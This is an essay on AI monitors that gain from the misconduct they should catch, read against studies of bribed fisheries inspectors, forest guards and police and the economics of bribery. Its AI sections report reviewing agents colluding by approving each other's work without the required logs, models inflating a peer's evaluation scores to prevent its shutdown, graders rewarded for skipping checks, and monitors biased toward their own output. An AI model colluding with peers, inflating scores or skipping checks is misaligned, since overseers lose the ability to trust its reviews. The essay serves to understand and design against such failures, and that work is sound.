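# When AI monitors gain from the misconduct they are meant to catch

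## Monitors, rents and three ways to profit from a violation

Fisheries inspectors on the South African coast meet boats at the small harbours where crews unload their catch. An inspector who finds undersized fish or banned gear can write a fine, or can take a box of fish from the skipper and sign the sheet that records a completed inspection. The political scientist Sundström found in *Covenants with broken swords* (2014) that inspectors do both.

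An official who can punish a violation can also take a bribe to ignore it, and people who police fisheries, forests and irrigation canals have often done so. Language models now monitor other AI systems by grading, filtering and approving their output, and these monitors might also come to gain from the misconduct they should catch.

The arrangement has three parties. The principal wants a rule kept and appoints a monitor to enforce it. In the South African case, the principal is the government's fisheries department. The monitor, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, checks whether the monitored party keeps the rule and reports or punishes breaches. The monitored party is anyone who must follow the rule, in this case the skipper.

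The principal depends on the monitor's report because it sees so little for itself. Roughly 400 inspectors in about 30 local offices cover the coast that Sundström studied, and once the fish has left the harbour, the head office has little evidence besides the signed sheet. A sheet from an honest inspection looks the same as one an inspector signed in exchange for a box of fish. To tell them apart, the head office would have to send a second person to inspect the same catch, and the skipper could bribe that person too.

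A rent is income that a monitor draws from its power over others, on top of its pay. It can be cash, goods or a favour to call in later. Rents overlap with corruption, which U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, defines as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". But monitors also let violations pass for other reasons, and some profit from violations without letting any pass. This section therefore separates three kinds of conduct.

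Collusion is an arrangement, spoken or not, in which monitor and monitored both gain because a breach or a missing check goes unreported. The box of fish is a clear example, since the skipper avoids the fine, the inspector gets the fish, and everyone else who lives off the same stock loses.

Tolerance means letting breaches pass without receiving anything in return, out of habit, loyalty, bias or a wish to avoid trouble. Sundström cites research from Tanzania in which village-based enforcers did not report neighbours who had caught illegal species. If such monitors benefit at all, it is by avoiding conflict with people they have to go on living with.

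In exploitation, a monitor profits from its power to punish by extorting money, inventing offences or keeping violations going. U4 gives the example of officers who extort bribes over transport violations and poaching, offences that are easy to detect and leave the officer in the stronger position. Exploitation harms the monitored party, who therefore has a reason to complain, whereas in collusion both parties have a reason to keep quiet.

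In practice, these categories overlap. An inspector may overlook an old schoolfriend's catch this year and receive a favour in three years' time, without either of them ever thinking of it as a deal. Sundström borrows a distinction between shirking, which is avoiding one's duties, and corruption, which is extracting a bribe from someone who breaks the rules, but adds that an inspector who has taken a bribe then shirks selectively, for the benefit of whoever paid. Shirking out of laziness and shirking for payment look the same to head office, so it can tell from a count of missed violations that a monitor is failing, but seldom why.

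### Why natural resources invite rents

A natural resource regime is a fishery, forest, pasture or irrigation system together with the rules on who may use it, how much and when, and the means of enforcing those rules. Many of these are common-pool resources, meaning that whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest, and it is hard to keep anyone out. A boat that exceeds its limit keeps all of the extra catch but shares the damage with the fleet. Users therefore have a constant incentive to break the rules, and to pay a monitor who could stop them. Some communities enforce the rules themselves, like herders who watch one another on shared pasture and punish those who break their promises. Elsewhere the state appoints officials to do it.

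Several features of the work make rents likely, starting with the value of the goods. Stop Illegal Fishing's *Corruption as a facilitator of illegal fishing* puts the value of African fisheries in 2011 at US$24 billion, with 12.3 million people employed. By 2007 almost all of South Africa's catch of abalone, an edible shellfish, was illegal, and the catch was well over 2,000 tons. An inspector's salary is small next to such sums, though whether a bribe is worthwhile also depends on the likelihood and consequences of getting caught.

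Inspections often happen far from head office, on piers and forest tracks, where there are few witnesses, and the people who see a bribe paid may profit from it. Witnesses can also be forced to leave. According to U4, Forest Service officers in Kenya's highlands allocated forest land for logging and farming in exchange for illegal payments, and evictions of the communities living there removed people who might have testified.

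Repeated contact also matters because no court will enforce a bribe, so each side has to find out whether the other will keep its word. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that this becomes manageable when violators and enforcers deal with each other over time. An inspector who has lived beside the same harbour for twenty years knows who pays and who talks, which a stranger would have to guess.

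### AI monitors in use in 2026

An AI monitor is an AI system, usually a language model, that reviews the outputs or actions of another system or of itself. The simplest kind grades answers. Developers use graders both to compare models and to train them. In training, the model learns from its grades, so grading errors become errors in what it learns. Some graders judge agents, which are models that take actions as well as produce text. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a grader for agents that operate a computer through its screen. This grader can rule on the evidence it already has or first probe the computer for more.

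A filter checks a user's request or a model's answer and blocks it if it belongs to a forbidden class. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards alongside alignment training, sealed-off test environments and monitoring. Companies also run automated filters on what their customers post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, screens advertisements for fraud this way.

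Other monitors review what an agent does. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a user's machine. It used to ask the user to approve individual commands, but since August 2026 a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, has checked them by default for most individual subscribers and small teams (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

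Before this change, users approved 97% of the requests put to them. In the study behind it, one routine request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the gap may be narrower in ordinary use. Still, the testers' decline over a session looks like tolerance from habit, without any bribe.

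Developers also monitor the agents they use internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

Finally, agents check one another by reviewing code or auditing records, and programming agents check themselves by reviewing changes they have just written. The same system is then the monitor in one step and the one being monitored in the next, a dual role that fisheries inspectors rarely have.

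The principal also depends on the monitor when the monitor is an AI. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in an internal security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words and word fragments long, and 1.2 million pieces of files on a message board they had set up. METR's small team had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the team finished with doubts about whether the models' reports were true. Software agents leave an enormous record, whereas a fishing boat leaves hardly any record of what happened on the pier, but with so much to read the principal may end up just as reliant on the monitor's word.

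### What an AI monitor could gain

An inspector can eat the fish or sell it, but a language model has no household or bank account, so comparing the two requires first defining "gain". For a model, it could mean reward during training, feedback that the system remembers while it works, revenue for the company that runs it, or progress toward a goal of the system's own. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

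During training, developers give a model's outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This works whether or not the model "wants" anything. The trouble for monitors starts with outcome rewards, which depend only on whether a verdict turned out right. *VeriCUA* points out that such a reward scores a correct verdict the same whether or not the grader probed first. Its own reward does take account of probing. Skipping the probe raises the reward for a correct verdict and increases the penalty for a wrong one. The aim is to teach the grader to stop once it has enough evidence.

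Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PROVE* that if the work under review is right more than half the time, a reviewer with no evidence gets a higher average reward by approving than by refusing. They also trained reviewers with a reward that depended on whether the reviewer had the required evidence when it gave its verdict, and approval without evidence nearly disappeared. This shows that training rewards can shape how a model reviews, but it is still conjecture, though reasonable, that any reviewer now on the market learned from its training to skip checks.

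Feedback held in memory can change an agent's behavior without further training. In the game that Luo and colleagues used, which an earlier team had designed, two agents work side by side for ten rounds. In each round, both complete a task and then judge the other's work. The rule allows an agent to approve work only after reading the other's complete work log. But the logs are thousands of characters long, and the messages between the agents have room for only about a thousand in all, so the rule always requires rejection. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the facts. Since the work is correct 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule is usually marked wrong. By the fourth round, one agent had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." It then approved the other's work, and the feedback marked it right. The other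 agent gradually made the same change.

This meets the definition of collusion because both sides score better when a missing check goes unreported. No one proposed a deal, and nothing in the sequence requires an intent to deceive. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier team saw agents start approving each other without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models, so this sense of gain is documented, at least in the laboratory. The set-up is severe because the agents could not obtain the evidence, and a workplace where logs are shared freely would put less pressure on them.

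When the gain is revenue, it goes to the company, not the monitor. Internal Meta documents that Reuters saw give the clearest example. According to Horwitz and Tham, Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. Advertisers who fall below that threshold but still look like scammers pay higher rates, which resemble a fine that Meta keeps. The Reuters text in Gulf Times reports an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements shown to users each day and about $7 billion a year in revenue from them.

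Meta says it charges the higher rates to deter suspect advertisers, and a company spokesman said the documents "present a selective view". *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the state had sued the company. The evidence for the threshold and the revenue comes from Meta's own documents, but the claim that Meta set the threshold where it did for the sake of the revenue is an allegation. Not every company earns money from its monitor's work. Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for the computation that its classifier uses, so the company pays for each check on those plans.

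An AI monitor would most resemble the inspector with the box of fish if it had a goal of its own, but the evidence for this is the weakest. In the tests behind *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model examined sometimes put protecting another model, a goal nobody had assigned, ahead of its assigned goal. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that the misconduct included raising a peer's evaluation scores to keep it from being shut down. It also stresses that the researchers define the behaviour by its results and do not claim a genuine social motive. The behaviour is documented under test conditions, but it remains conjecture that a monitor in everyday use has a lasting goal that other systems' violations advance, or that copies of one model would knowingly cover for each other.

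A biased monitor can have the same effect as a corrupt one even when it gains nothing, so a principal who looks only for what the monitor stands to gain would miss the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk and correctness, and changed only how each action appeared in the conversation. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a piece of insecure code. Khullar and colleagues doubt that the bias has the same roots as deliberate collusion between AI systems, but they find the consequences similar, because in both cases a bad action passes review.

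## What fisheries inspectors and forest guards gained from violations

Most studies of corruption and the environment compare countries, relating a corruption index to a measure such as forest loss. National figures cannot show how individual inspectors deal with skippers, so Sundström held 43 confidential interviews between January and April 2014. Thirty-four were with inspectors of the Compliance Directorate, the branch of South Africa's fisheries department that enforces the fishing rules. The others were with four former senior managers of the directorate, two journalists who cover fisheries, a professor who studies the politics of fishing, and two leaders of fishermen's associations.

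Sundström selected inspectors for variety, not at random. They came from areas with a lot of poaching and areas with less, and included both heads of local offices, known as substations, and their subordinates. Their time in the job ranged from less than a year to more than forty years. He also looked for inspectors who had left the service, expecting them to talk more freely, and two had retired within the past year. The directorate's management approved the interviews and told its staff along the coast that he might want to talk to them about the difficulties of enforcement, but he never told management who had taken part.

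Sundström took notes and made no recordings, to keep the interviews confidential. Several inspectors admitted to taking bribes. Others first denied knowing of any corruption, then a few minutes later described colleagues who regularly took bribes. One inspector claimed never to have taken a bribe, although several colleagues had singled this person out as notoriously corrupt. When Sundström raised the matter at a second interview, the inspector admitted to some of it.

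Sundström assumes that several of the others lied about their own conduct. He argues that this does little harm to the study because he wanted to know how bribery works, and people explained that in detail even when they said only their colleagues took bribes.

### Money, fish and friendship

Sundström sorts what the inspectors received into finance, food and friendship. In one example of finance, a fish meal factory had an illegal proportion of one species in its catches, and the owner offered to pay an inspector to record a better figure. The inspector left with a thick wad of cash. Another inspector said that he and his colleagues could remove half a million rand's worth of fish from the records, and that they earned very little.

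Inspectors also commonly received food, usually hake or crayfish by the box. At one landing site, inspectors arrived in two cars, left one by the harbour to appear on duty, and drove off together in the other, according to an inspector who had often done this.

Gifts in kind also left people unsure whether they had done anything wrong. One inspector had accepted rugby tickets from boat owners and boxes of fish from fishing companies, and felt that this was acceptable. The inspector explained that the companies handed over the boxes in the office and not on the pier, where people would have seen. Five minutes later, the same inspector said that taking a box of fish was wrong.

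Friendship is the vaguest of the three, because the inspector may receive nothing at the time. Inspectors had gone to school with poachers or were their cousins, and both sides kept rough track of who owed whom a favor. One inspector asked how anyone could enforce the law on an old friend, and admitted to having ignored violations too.

The gift often came before there was any offence to overlook. A fisherman would hand over some fish, ask for nothing, and see how the inspector reacted. "They are preparing your mind," said one inspector, who expected the request to follow the next day. Small gifts help fishermen deal with the fact that no court will enforce a bribe. The fish are worth little, the inspector's reaction shows whether a larger offer would be safe, and if the inspector refuses, nobody can prove that the gift was a bribe.

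In many of the accounts, the fisherman initiated the exchange, and one inspector said it was quite common for people to offer money when caught. But some inspectors sought out gifts, arguing over who would inspect boats whose skippers were known for giving away good boxes of hake. Those who missed out waited for their turn the following week.

In *Corruption in the Commons*, an earlier study, Sundström interviewed small-scale fishermen about why they kept or broke the rules. They said their choice depended a good deal on whether they expected inspectors and other fishermen to ask for bribes or accept them. Once both sides expect a payment, it makes much less sense to ask who started it, because the skipper who offers and the inspector who hints are each acting on what they think the other wants.

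### What the payments bought

Researchers often describe enforcement as a game in which a resource user chooses whether to comply and an enforcer chooses whether to enforce. In a version by the political scientist Sjöstedt, which Sundström adapts, both players do best when users comply and the government enforces, because the fish last and the government spends little on chasing offenders. They can also get stuck in a situation where users break the rules and nobody enforces them. Sundström replaces the government with an individual inspector. He finds that "not enforce" is too simple a label for what bribed inspectors do, and divides their behavior into inadequate enforcement, information-sharing and involvement.

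Inadequate enforcement includes doing nothing. Some inspectors stayed in the office or went to the shopping mall, and when they did go to a landing site, they stood by and took no action. Others deliberately put a mistake on a fine so that the fisherman's lawyer could contest it and the court would throw it out. Some recorded fewer bins of fish than the boat had landed, or the wrong species. A deliberately flawed fine is harder for head office to spot than a missing one, because the file shows that an inspector found a violation and acted on it.

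Inspectors also sold warnings. The directorate runs secret operations against poachers, some at night, and a phone call is enough to reveal one. One inspector estimated that an informant could earn an extra half a month's salary this way. Another said that information leaked from every station.

Leaking information does more damage than ignoring a violation because it undermines other people's work. An inspector who ignores an undersized catch lets one boat off, but a colleague may still stop the same boat the next day. If an inspector warns a poacher about a raid, the work of everyone taking part is wasted. The honest participants also cannot easily tell which colleague leaked the plan, so they have reason to distrust all of them.

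Police officers can sell the same kind of information. Marais (2026), in *Gqeberha cop in the dock for alleged ties to perlemoen 'kingpin'*, reported on 4 December that a police official in the coastal city of Gqeberha had appeared in court on a charge, still unproven, of selling operational details to the head of an illegal abalone business.

Sundström uses "involvement" to mean that inspectors join in the offence. One substation manager told friends where to land their catch and promised to have inspectors hide it. He changed the number plates on an official car at night. When a subordinate brought in a bag of confiscated crayfish as evidence, it vanished from the station while only the two of them were there. Abalone later turned up in a freezer at the manager's home, and according to the subordinate, nothing happened to the manager. A newspaper journalist told Sundström that anyone who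 wanted really good crayfish should go to the inspector.

Sundström thinks involvement is probably the worst of these and inadequate enforcement the mildest, with leaks in between. One of his inspectors disagreed and called the informants the bigger problem for management. The inspector may have a point, because someone who steals abalone can take only as much as fits in a car and a freezer, while one phone call from an informant can protect a gang's whole night of poaching.

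Bribery also affects fishermen who have never paid a bribe. In *Corruption and regulatory compliance*, Sundström reports an experiment in which small-scale fishermen in South Africa were less willing to follow the rules if they perceived officials as corrupt. Petty corruption at the harbour had at least as large an effect as corruption among senior politicians and officials. If this holds outside the experiment, an inspector who takes a bribe lets one violation pass and encourages more, which creates more occasions for bribes.

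### Why it costs more to stay honest

Sundström uses the term "enforcement dilemma" for anything that hinders an officer from enforcing the law. Earlier researchers had described one that arises when officers live among the people they police. He adds two that come from corruption, one in the courts and one in the inspectors' own organisation.

In South Africa, breaking the fishing law is a criminal offence. When an inspector writes a fine, it goes to the local Magistrate's office, the lowest level of court, where a clerk processes it and a judge then imposes it. Inspectors told Sundström that fishermen with money or contacts could make a fine disappear during this process. One inspector, who had stopped writing fines, said the court withdrew most of them.

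An inspector who fines a skipper has to do the paperwork and face an angry man, perhaps one who lives in the same street. If the court then makes the fine disappear, the inspector has gone to that trouble for nothing, and the skipper has learned that the inspector's threats are empty. The inspector quoted above complained that fishermen no longer took the inspectors' word seriously. The inspector could still accept the box of fish instead. Corruption at the court therefore gives an inspector less reason to be honest, even if no one at the court has ever spoken to the inspector.

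The evidence about what happened in the courts is weaker than the evidence about what happened on the pier. Inspectors could see that a fine had disappeared, but they seldom saw anyone pay a bribe to get rid of it, and one admitted not knowing what was going on in such cases. Sundström's list of interviewees includes no clerks or magistrates. Some fines may have failed because a colleague deliberately spoiled them, and others because the case was weak. A fine that fails for an innocent reason is just as discouraging to an inspector who believes someone paid a bribe to get rid of it.

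The language models in the ten-round reviewing game also dropped a rule after following it had repeatedly gained them nothing. But the inspectors gave up out of frustration and still knew that the catch was illegal, whereas the models' notes show that they changed their idea of what they ought to do.

The second dilemma concerns the inspectors' own superiors. Inspectors described each substation's manager as the boss of a private domain, and often as the most corrupt person in it. When one newcomer wrote up an offender, a supervisor who had been there for more than twenty years said a warning would have been enough. Another inspector reported a colleague for taking bribes, but the supervisor defended the colleague and higher management did nothing.

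Inspectors spoke of managers who took money and cases of wine from companies that wanted fishing quotas. A former chief director said that companies also sent large gifts to the department's scientists, who advised on who could fish. The scientists kept big freezers in their offices, supposedly for samples. When the director tried to stop the gifts, the scientists asked the companies to deliver them to their homes.

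These managers could affect what an inspector did without taking a share of the inspector's fish, because everyone knew about them. An inspector caught with abalone kept a job in the department, and colleagues concluded that the offence was not very serious. Reporting a colleague was dangerous. One inspector feared that somebody in the special investigations unit would know the person named in a complaint and tell that person about it. One interviewee called whistle-blowing "suicide", and another, a journalist, said that the department had suspended a man who made his complaint public.

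An honest inspector therefore gave up the bribes, gained no credit with the manager, and could not safely complain to anyone, while a corrupt one had extra income and the trust of colleagues who also took bribes. The abstract of Sundström's doctoral thesis, *Corruption in Governance of the Commons*, adds that honest officials were isolated and received nothing beyond their salaries.

Some faced worse than isolation. In *Violence and the Costs of Honesty*, Sundström interviewed South African officials who enforced the rules in places where gangs ran the poaching. Those who refused bribes received violent threats from members of the public and corrupt colleagues. He concludes that officials accepted bribes partly to stay safe. An inspector who takes bribes does not necessarily profit from violations, because an official who takes money under threat may be worse off than if nobody had offered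 any. If refusing could get an inspector hurt, the size of a bribe also does little to explain why the inspector accepted it.

Refusing bribes gets harder as more colleagues take them. An inspector who takes bribes at an honest station has to hide it from everyone, but once all the others are taking them, the one who still refuses is a threat to the rest and has reason to be afraid. Sundström compares this to a social dilemma, in which it makes sense for each person to join in as long as the others seem to be doing so, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. He infers that reforms aimed only at officers in the harbours may fail if their superiors carry on as before.

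### Forest guards in Rajasthan and rangers in Uganda

Bribery in the harbours was irregular, depending on who had landed what and who was on duty. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, payments to forest guards were more regular. *Understanding illegality and corruption in forest management* (Sundström, 2016) describes research by the geographer Paul Robbins, based on 162 interviews with villagers and forest officials around a wildlife sanctuary. The law allowed villagers to collect only limited amounts of fallen wood, and those who wanted more paid a junior forest guard every week or month. The guard passed part of the money to senior staff, who knew about the payments. There was a similar arrangement in the canal irrigation systems of southern India, where officials paid for their posts.

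The bribes villagers had to give depended on their status. Some of the richer villagers gave parties for the foresters, with food and drink, and got the most valuable forest products in return. People outside this village elite had to pay larger bribes for products of the same or lower quality, and some could not afford to pay at all. Sundström's category of friendship helps to explain the difference. A guard may value good relations with an influential family more than cash, which is all a poor household can offer.

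Robbins describes the result as a second set of rules that everyone involved understood. Money and connections decided who could take what, instead of the forest department's official regulations. He points out that neoclassical and Marxist economics would both expect this to damage the forest. In neoclassical terms, bribes let people take wood for less than it is worth, so they take too much. In Marxist terms, people with capital take too much because bribes let them use the state to extend their control over nature.

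In the other forest studies in Sundström's review, sometimes the loggers wanted the bribe and sometimes the officials did. In northern Benin, where Siebert and Elwert interviewed 34 people from the forest sector along with senior officials and international experts, a bribe cost loggers less than the legal documents, so even those who could have obtained a permit had a reason to pay one. Loggers' feelings about the foresters depended on whether they themselves could buy access. A video from Brazil shows enforcement officials asking a timber company's employee for money in return for dropping a large fine.

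Experts told the researcher Miller that some officials in Costa Rica took bribes to issue genuine permits and leave them unstamped. The logger could then use the same permit for several loads, and anyone who stopped the truck would see a valid document. Like the inspector's signed sheet, the permit became a false record that protected the people who had made the deal, because later checks would rely on it.

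Wildlife rangers work under similar conditions, often far from anyone who could watch them. *'Such misconducts don't make a good ranger'*, a study by Moreto and colleagues in the *British Journal of Criminology*, examines wrongdoing by rangers in Uganda. It treats rangers as law enforcement officers who, like the police, are open to misconduct as well as corruption. This covers more than bribery, since misconduct need not involve a payment.

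### How common the deals are

One of the South African inspectors knew of only three substations without corrupt officials, out of eleven on one part of the coast. The inspector said that removing every corrupt inspector there would leave about thirty out of two hundred. These figures are one person's estimate of what colleagues do in private. Sundström says that the way he chose interviewees cannot show how common bribery is, although they agreed that it was close to endemic.

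The inspectors' agreement gives the estimate some support, since they worked at different stations and Sundström kept their names from management, but it is still an estimate. He chose South Africa partly because it was already known for corruption, and he chose inspectors for variety, so neither the country nor the sample is typical of fisheries in general. Inspectors who work together also hear the same rumours. An inspector with a grudge against a manager could exaggerate without much risk, because anonymity made the accusation hard to answer.

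Interviewing more people does not solve this. For a report on the timber trade in southern Tanzania, the wildlife-trade organisation Traffic interviewed 87 people, most of them timber traders, and 82% agreed that log exports involved corruption. That figure measures how many people believed this, and the share of exports that involved a bribe could be much higher or lower.

Human Rights Watch compared Indonesia's timber consumption with its legal supply and concluded that loggers had felled more than half of the timber illegally between 2003 and 2006. This calculation estimates the size of the illegal harvest, but it cannot separate wood that an official took money to ignore from wood that no official saw. Burgess and colleagues used satellite images of Indonesia and found that forest cover fell before local elections, which fits the theory that politicians have the rules relaxed to win support.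 The images do not show what anyone gained from the logging.

Direct measures of corruption have produced less clear results than the interviews. Mendes and Porto built a corruption index for 538 municipalities in the Brazilian Amazon, using independent audits rather than people's opinions. They found no link between corruption and deforestation across the region's nine states. In Mato Grosso and Pará, the two states with the worst deforestation, corruption did account for part of the difference in deforestation between municipalities. But the index covers corruption in local government as a whole, so a weak link does not show that forest guards were honest.

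Court records are the firmest evidence of such deals. In the early 2000s, investigators in South Africa uncovered a large rock lobster poaching operation run by a fishing company. A court fined one of its directors a million rand on 301 charges of corruption for bribing fishery inspectors. Eighteen fishery officers were also found guilty, and had to pay fines and hand back the bribes. These were only the officers caught in one operation, and nobody knows how many others on the coast were taking fish or money at the time.

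## When a bribe pays, and whether higher wages stop it

The eighteen fishery officers in the rock lobster case eventually lost money, but they could not have known this when they took the bribes. They could weigh how much the company would pay, how likely they were to be caught, and what they would lose if they were. Economists use the same quantities to work out when a bribe is possible. The calculation leaves out friendship and fear, which mattered to many of the inspectors Sundström interviewed, but it shows which changes to pay and punishment could affect bribery.

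### The bribe condition

Suppose an inspector catches a skipper, who now faces a fine F. The skipper offers a bribe in return for a clean report. Head office discovers the deal with probability q. If it does, the skipper pays the fine after all, and the inspector loses an amount L, which includes the value of the job and any penalty. Assume the inspector keeps the bribe either way, and both care only about how much money they make or lose on average.

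An honest report costs the skipper F. A deal costs the bribe plus qF on average, because the skipper still owes the fine if head office finds out. The skipper will therefore pay at most F − qF, or (1 − q)F. The inspector expects to lose qL through the deal, and so wants a bribe of at least that much. Some bribe suits both of them as long as qL is less than (1 − q)F, or equivalently q is less than F/(F + L), and the deals end once q exceeds that threshold.

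With a fine of 10,000 and a loss of 40,000, head office has to discover 20% of the deals (10,000/50,000) to stop them. Doubling the fine to 20,000 raises this threshold to 33% (20,000/60,000), because the skipper has more to gain from the inspector's silence and nothing has changed for the inspector.

| Fine F | Inspector's loss L | Chance of discovery q | Most the skipper pays | Least the inspector accepts | Deal possible? |
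|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 25% | 7,500 | 10,000 | No |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 25% | 15,000 | 10,000 | Yes |

A higher fine can still deter some skippers, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the skipper and inspector split the gain from the bribe evenly, breaking the rule costs the skipper 7,500 on average with the lower fine and 13,000 with the higher one. If the inspector settles for the minimum, the average cost rises only from 5,000 to 6,000. So a harsher fine may lead some people to obey the rule while making it easier for others to bribe their way out.

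Punishing the bribe works better than punishing the violation. If a skipper who gets caught bribing owes 20,000 on top of the original 10,000 fine, the threshold drops from 20% to about 14%, because the skipper now has a reason to avoid the deal. The court in the lobster case did this when it fined the company director for bribery.

In the harbours Sundström studied, L was often small, because even an inspector caught with abalone could stay in the department. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%, so bribery would still pay even if head office discovered nearly every deal.

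### Paying monitors enough to lose

For most officials, the largest part of L is the job, but an official who is fired loses little if another job pays as well. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed checking enforcers' work and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed.

The bribe condition implies that the loss L must be at least (1 − q)F/q to rule out every deal. With a fine of 10,000, that is 40,000 if head office discovers 20% of deals, 90,000 if it discovers 10%, and 190,000 if it discovers 5%. A principal can make up for weak checks with higher pay, but the pay needed rises steeply as checks weaken, and no salary is high enough if nobody ever checks.

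The timing of the extra pay also matters. Becker and Stigler work backwards from the end of an enforcer's career. In a simplified two-period version, an inspector in the last period has only that period's extra pay to lose, so it must be large enough to deter a bribe by itself. In the first period, the inspector would also lose the extra pay still to come, so ordinary wages are enough, ignoring interest. This is a reason to offer a generous pension that an officer forfeits on dismissal. Recruits could put up a bond when they join so that the government does not bear the whole expense.

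Becker and Stigler's other method was to give enforcers a share of the money that offenders pay. If the inspector in the example receives 30% of every fine, the smallest bribe he will accept rises by 3,000, because taking a bribe means giving up his share of the fine. At the extreme, private enforcers would earn all their income from such payments. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, models competing, profit-maximising private enforcers and concludes that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed, and that the existing division of work between public and private enforcers may be close to the best one.

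The economist Jean Tirole looked at how to reward the report itself. In his 1986 model, a principal employs a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor does not always find proof. He cannot forge it, but he can hide it and claim he found nothing. When a report is empty, the principal cannot tell whether the supervisor found no proof or the worker paid him to hide it.

Tirole's solution is to pay the supervisor more for a report with evidence than for an empty one, by enough to outbid the worker. In the harbour example, with a 10% chance of discovery, the skipper will pay up to 9,000, and the inspector already stands to lose 4,000 on average by taking a bribe. A reward of 5,000 for each proven violation would make up the difference. Such rewards cost money, but a supervisor may still be worth employing.

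A worker can also pay the supervisor not to look for misconduct, so that there is never any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if looking is cheap and likely to turn up evidence. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for an empty report and for one with evidence. The South African inspectors who left a car at the harbour and drove away before any boat came in had ensured that their report would be empty.

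### Keeping the price of a bribe secret

So far, the skipper has known what the inspector stands to lose, and so could work out how large a bribe to offer. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) asked what happens if the principal sets each monitor's pay at random and tells only the monitor.

In their basic model, a bribed monitor destroys the evidence, so the violator escapes the fine for good and only the monitor risks a loss. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 5,000 to the skipper, the fine is 10,000 and q is 10%. The skipper makes a single offer and pays the fine if the inspector refuses. If all inspectors have the same L, the skipper offers slightly more than qL. The offence stops being worthwhile when the bribe reaches 5,000, so each inspector's L must be 50,000 to deter it.

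Now suppose that half the inspectors, chosen at random, have an L of 50,000 and the other half have nothing to lose. Those with nothing to lose accept a very small bribe, but the others report the skipper, who then pays 10,000. The average cost is therefore 5,000, which cancels the gain. A bribe of 5,000 works on everyone but also cancels the gain, and any offer in between costs more than the small bribe without persuading more inspectors. The skipper can never profit, although the average L has fallen to 25,000. In the simple case where monitors differ in no other way, Ortner and Chassang find that random pay can save more than 50% for plausible values.

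The inspectors must have no way to prove what they earn, because an inspector who could show the skipper a payslip would reveal how large a bribe it would take. Secrecy would also be hard to keep in a harbour where inspectors and skippers have known each other for twenty years, since a skipper could learn from past offers which inspectors would take a small bribe.

Random pay can also backfire, because inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking a bribe, so skippers already have to guess who will accept one. Suppose few inspectors would accept a small bribe, and each equal increase in the offer persuades more of them than the last. Lowering one inspector's stake then makes a bribe much more likely to succeed, while raising another's by the same amount makes it only a little less likely, so random pay would help the skipper on balance.

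A principal rarely knows which case applies, so Ortner and Chassang suggest looking at the inspectors' reports. A fall in reported crime after a policy change could mean less crime or more bribery. But if skippers do not know which inspectors have more at stake, they should offend equally often whichever kind they face. If the inspectors with more at stake report more crime, they are probably refusing more bribes, and the principal should set pay so that inspectors have more at stake.

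They also distinguish between the short run and the long run. When a new scheme starts, violators may assume that monitors are honest and never try a bribe. Later they try bribes and learn which monitors will accept. A trial that ends early could therefore make a scheme look more resistant to bribery than it is.

### Doubling police pay in Ghana

In July 2010, Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly in the hope of reducing bribery on the roads. The police had historically been the worst paid of the country's public sector workers. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compare them with Ghana's customs officers and the police in neighbouring Burkina Faso, neither of whom got the raise.

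The data came from the drivers of 2,147 trucks travelling between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, almost 1,000 kilometres away. Between 2006 and 2012, a trade project funded by the United States gave the drivers forms to record each stop, the type of official, the delay and the amount they paid. The drivers paid an average of 27 bribes per trip.

After the raise, the police spent 19% more time arguing for a bribe, relative to customs officers, and took 25 to 28% (about 25 US cents) more at each stop. They also let 19% of trucks pass without paying, up from 10%. But they stopped trucks 8% more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before, and the bribes were larger.

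The estimate for the size of the bribes is less certain than the one for time. Police bribes had been rising relative to those of customs officers since 2008, so the raise may not explain all of the increase. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang also compared what the same trucks paid in the two countries, and bribes to the Ghanaian police again went up. When they reran the analysis as if the raise had come a year earlier, they found no effect. Even if the police were following an existing trend, doubling their pay did not reverse it.

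The government raised pay without increasing enforcement against corruption. This raised L in the bribe condition but left q unchanged, and if q was close to zero, doubling L would hardly have changed qL. The raise therefore tested only half of Becker and Stigler's proposal, which combined higher pay with checks.

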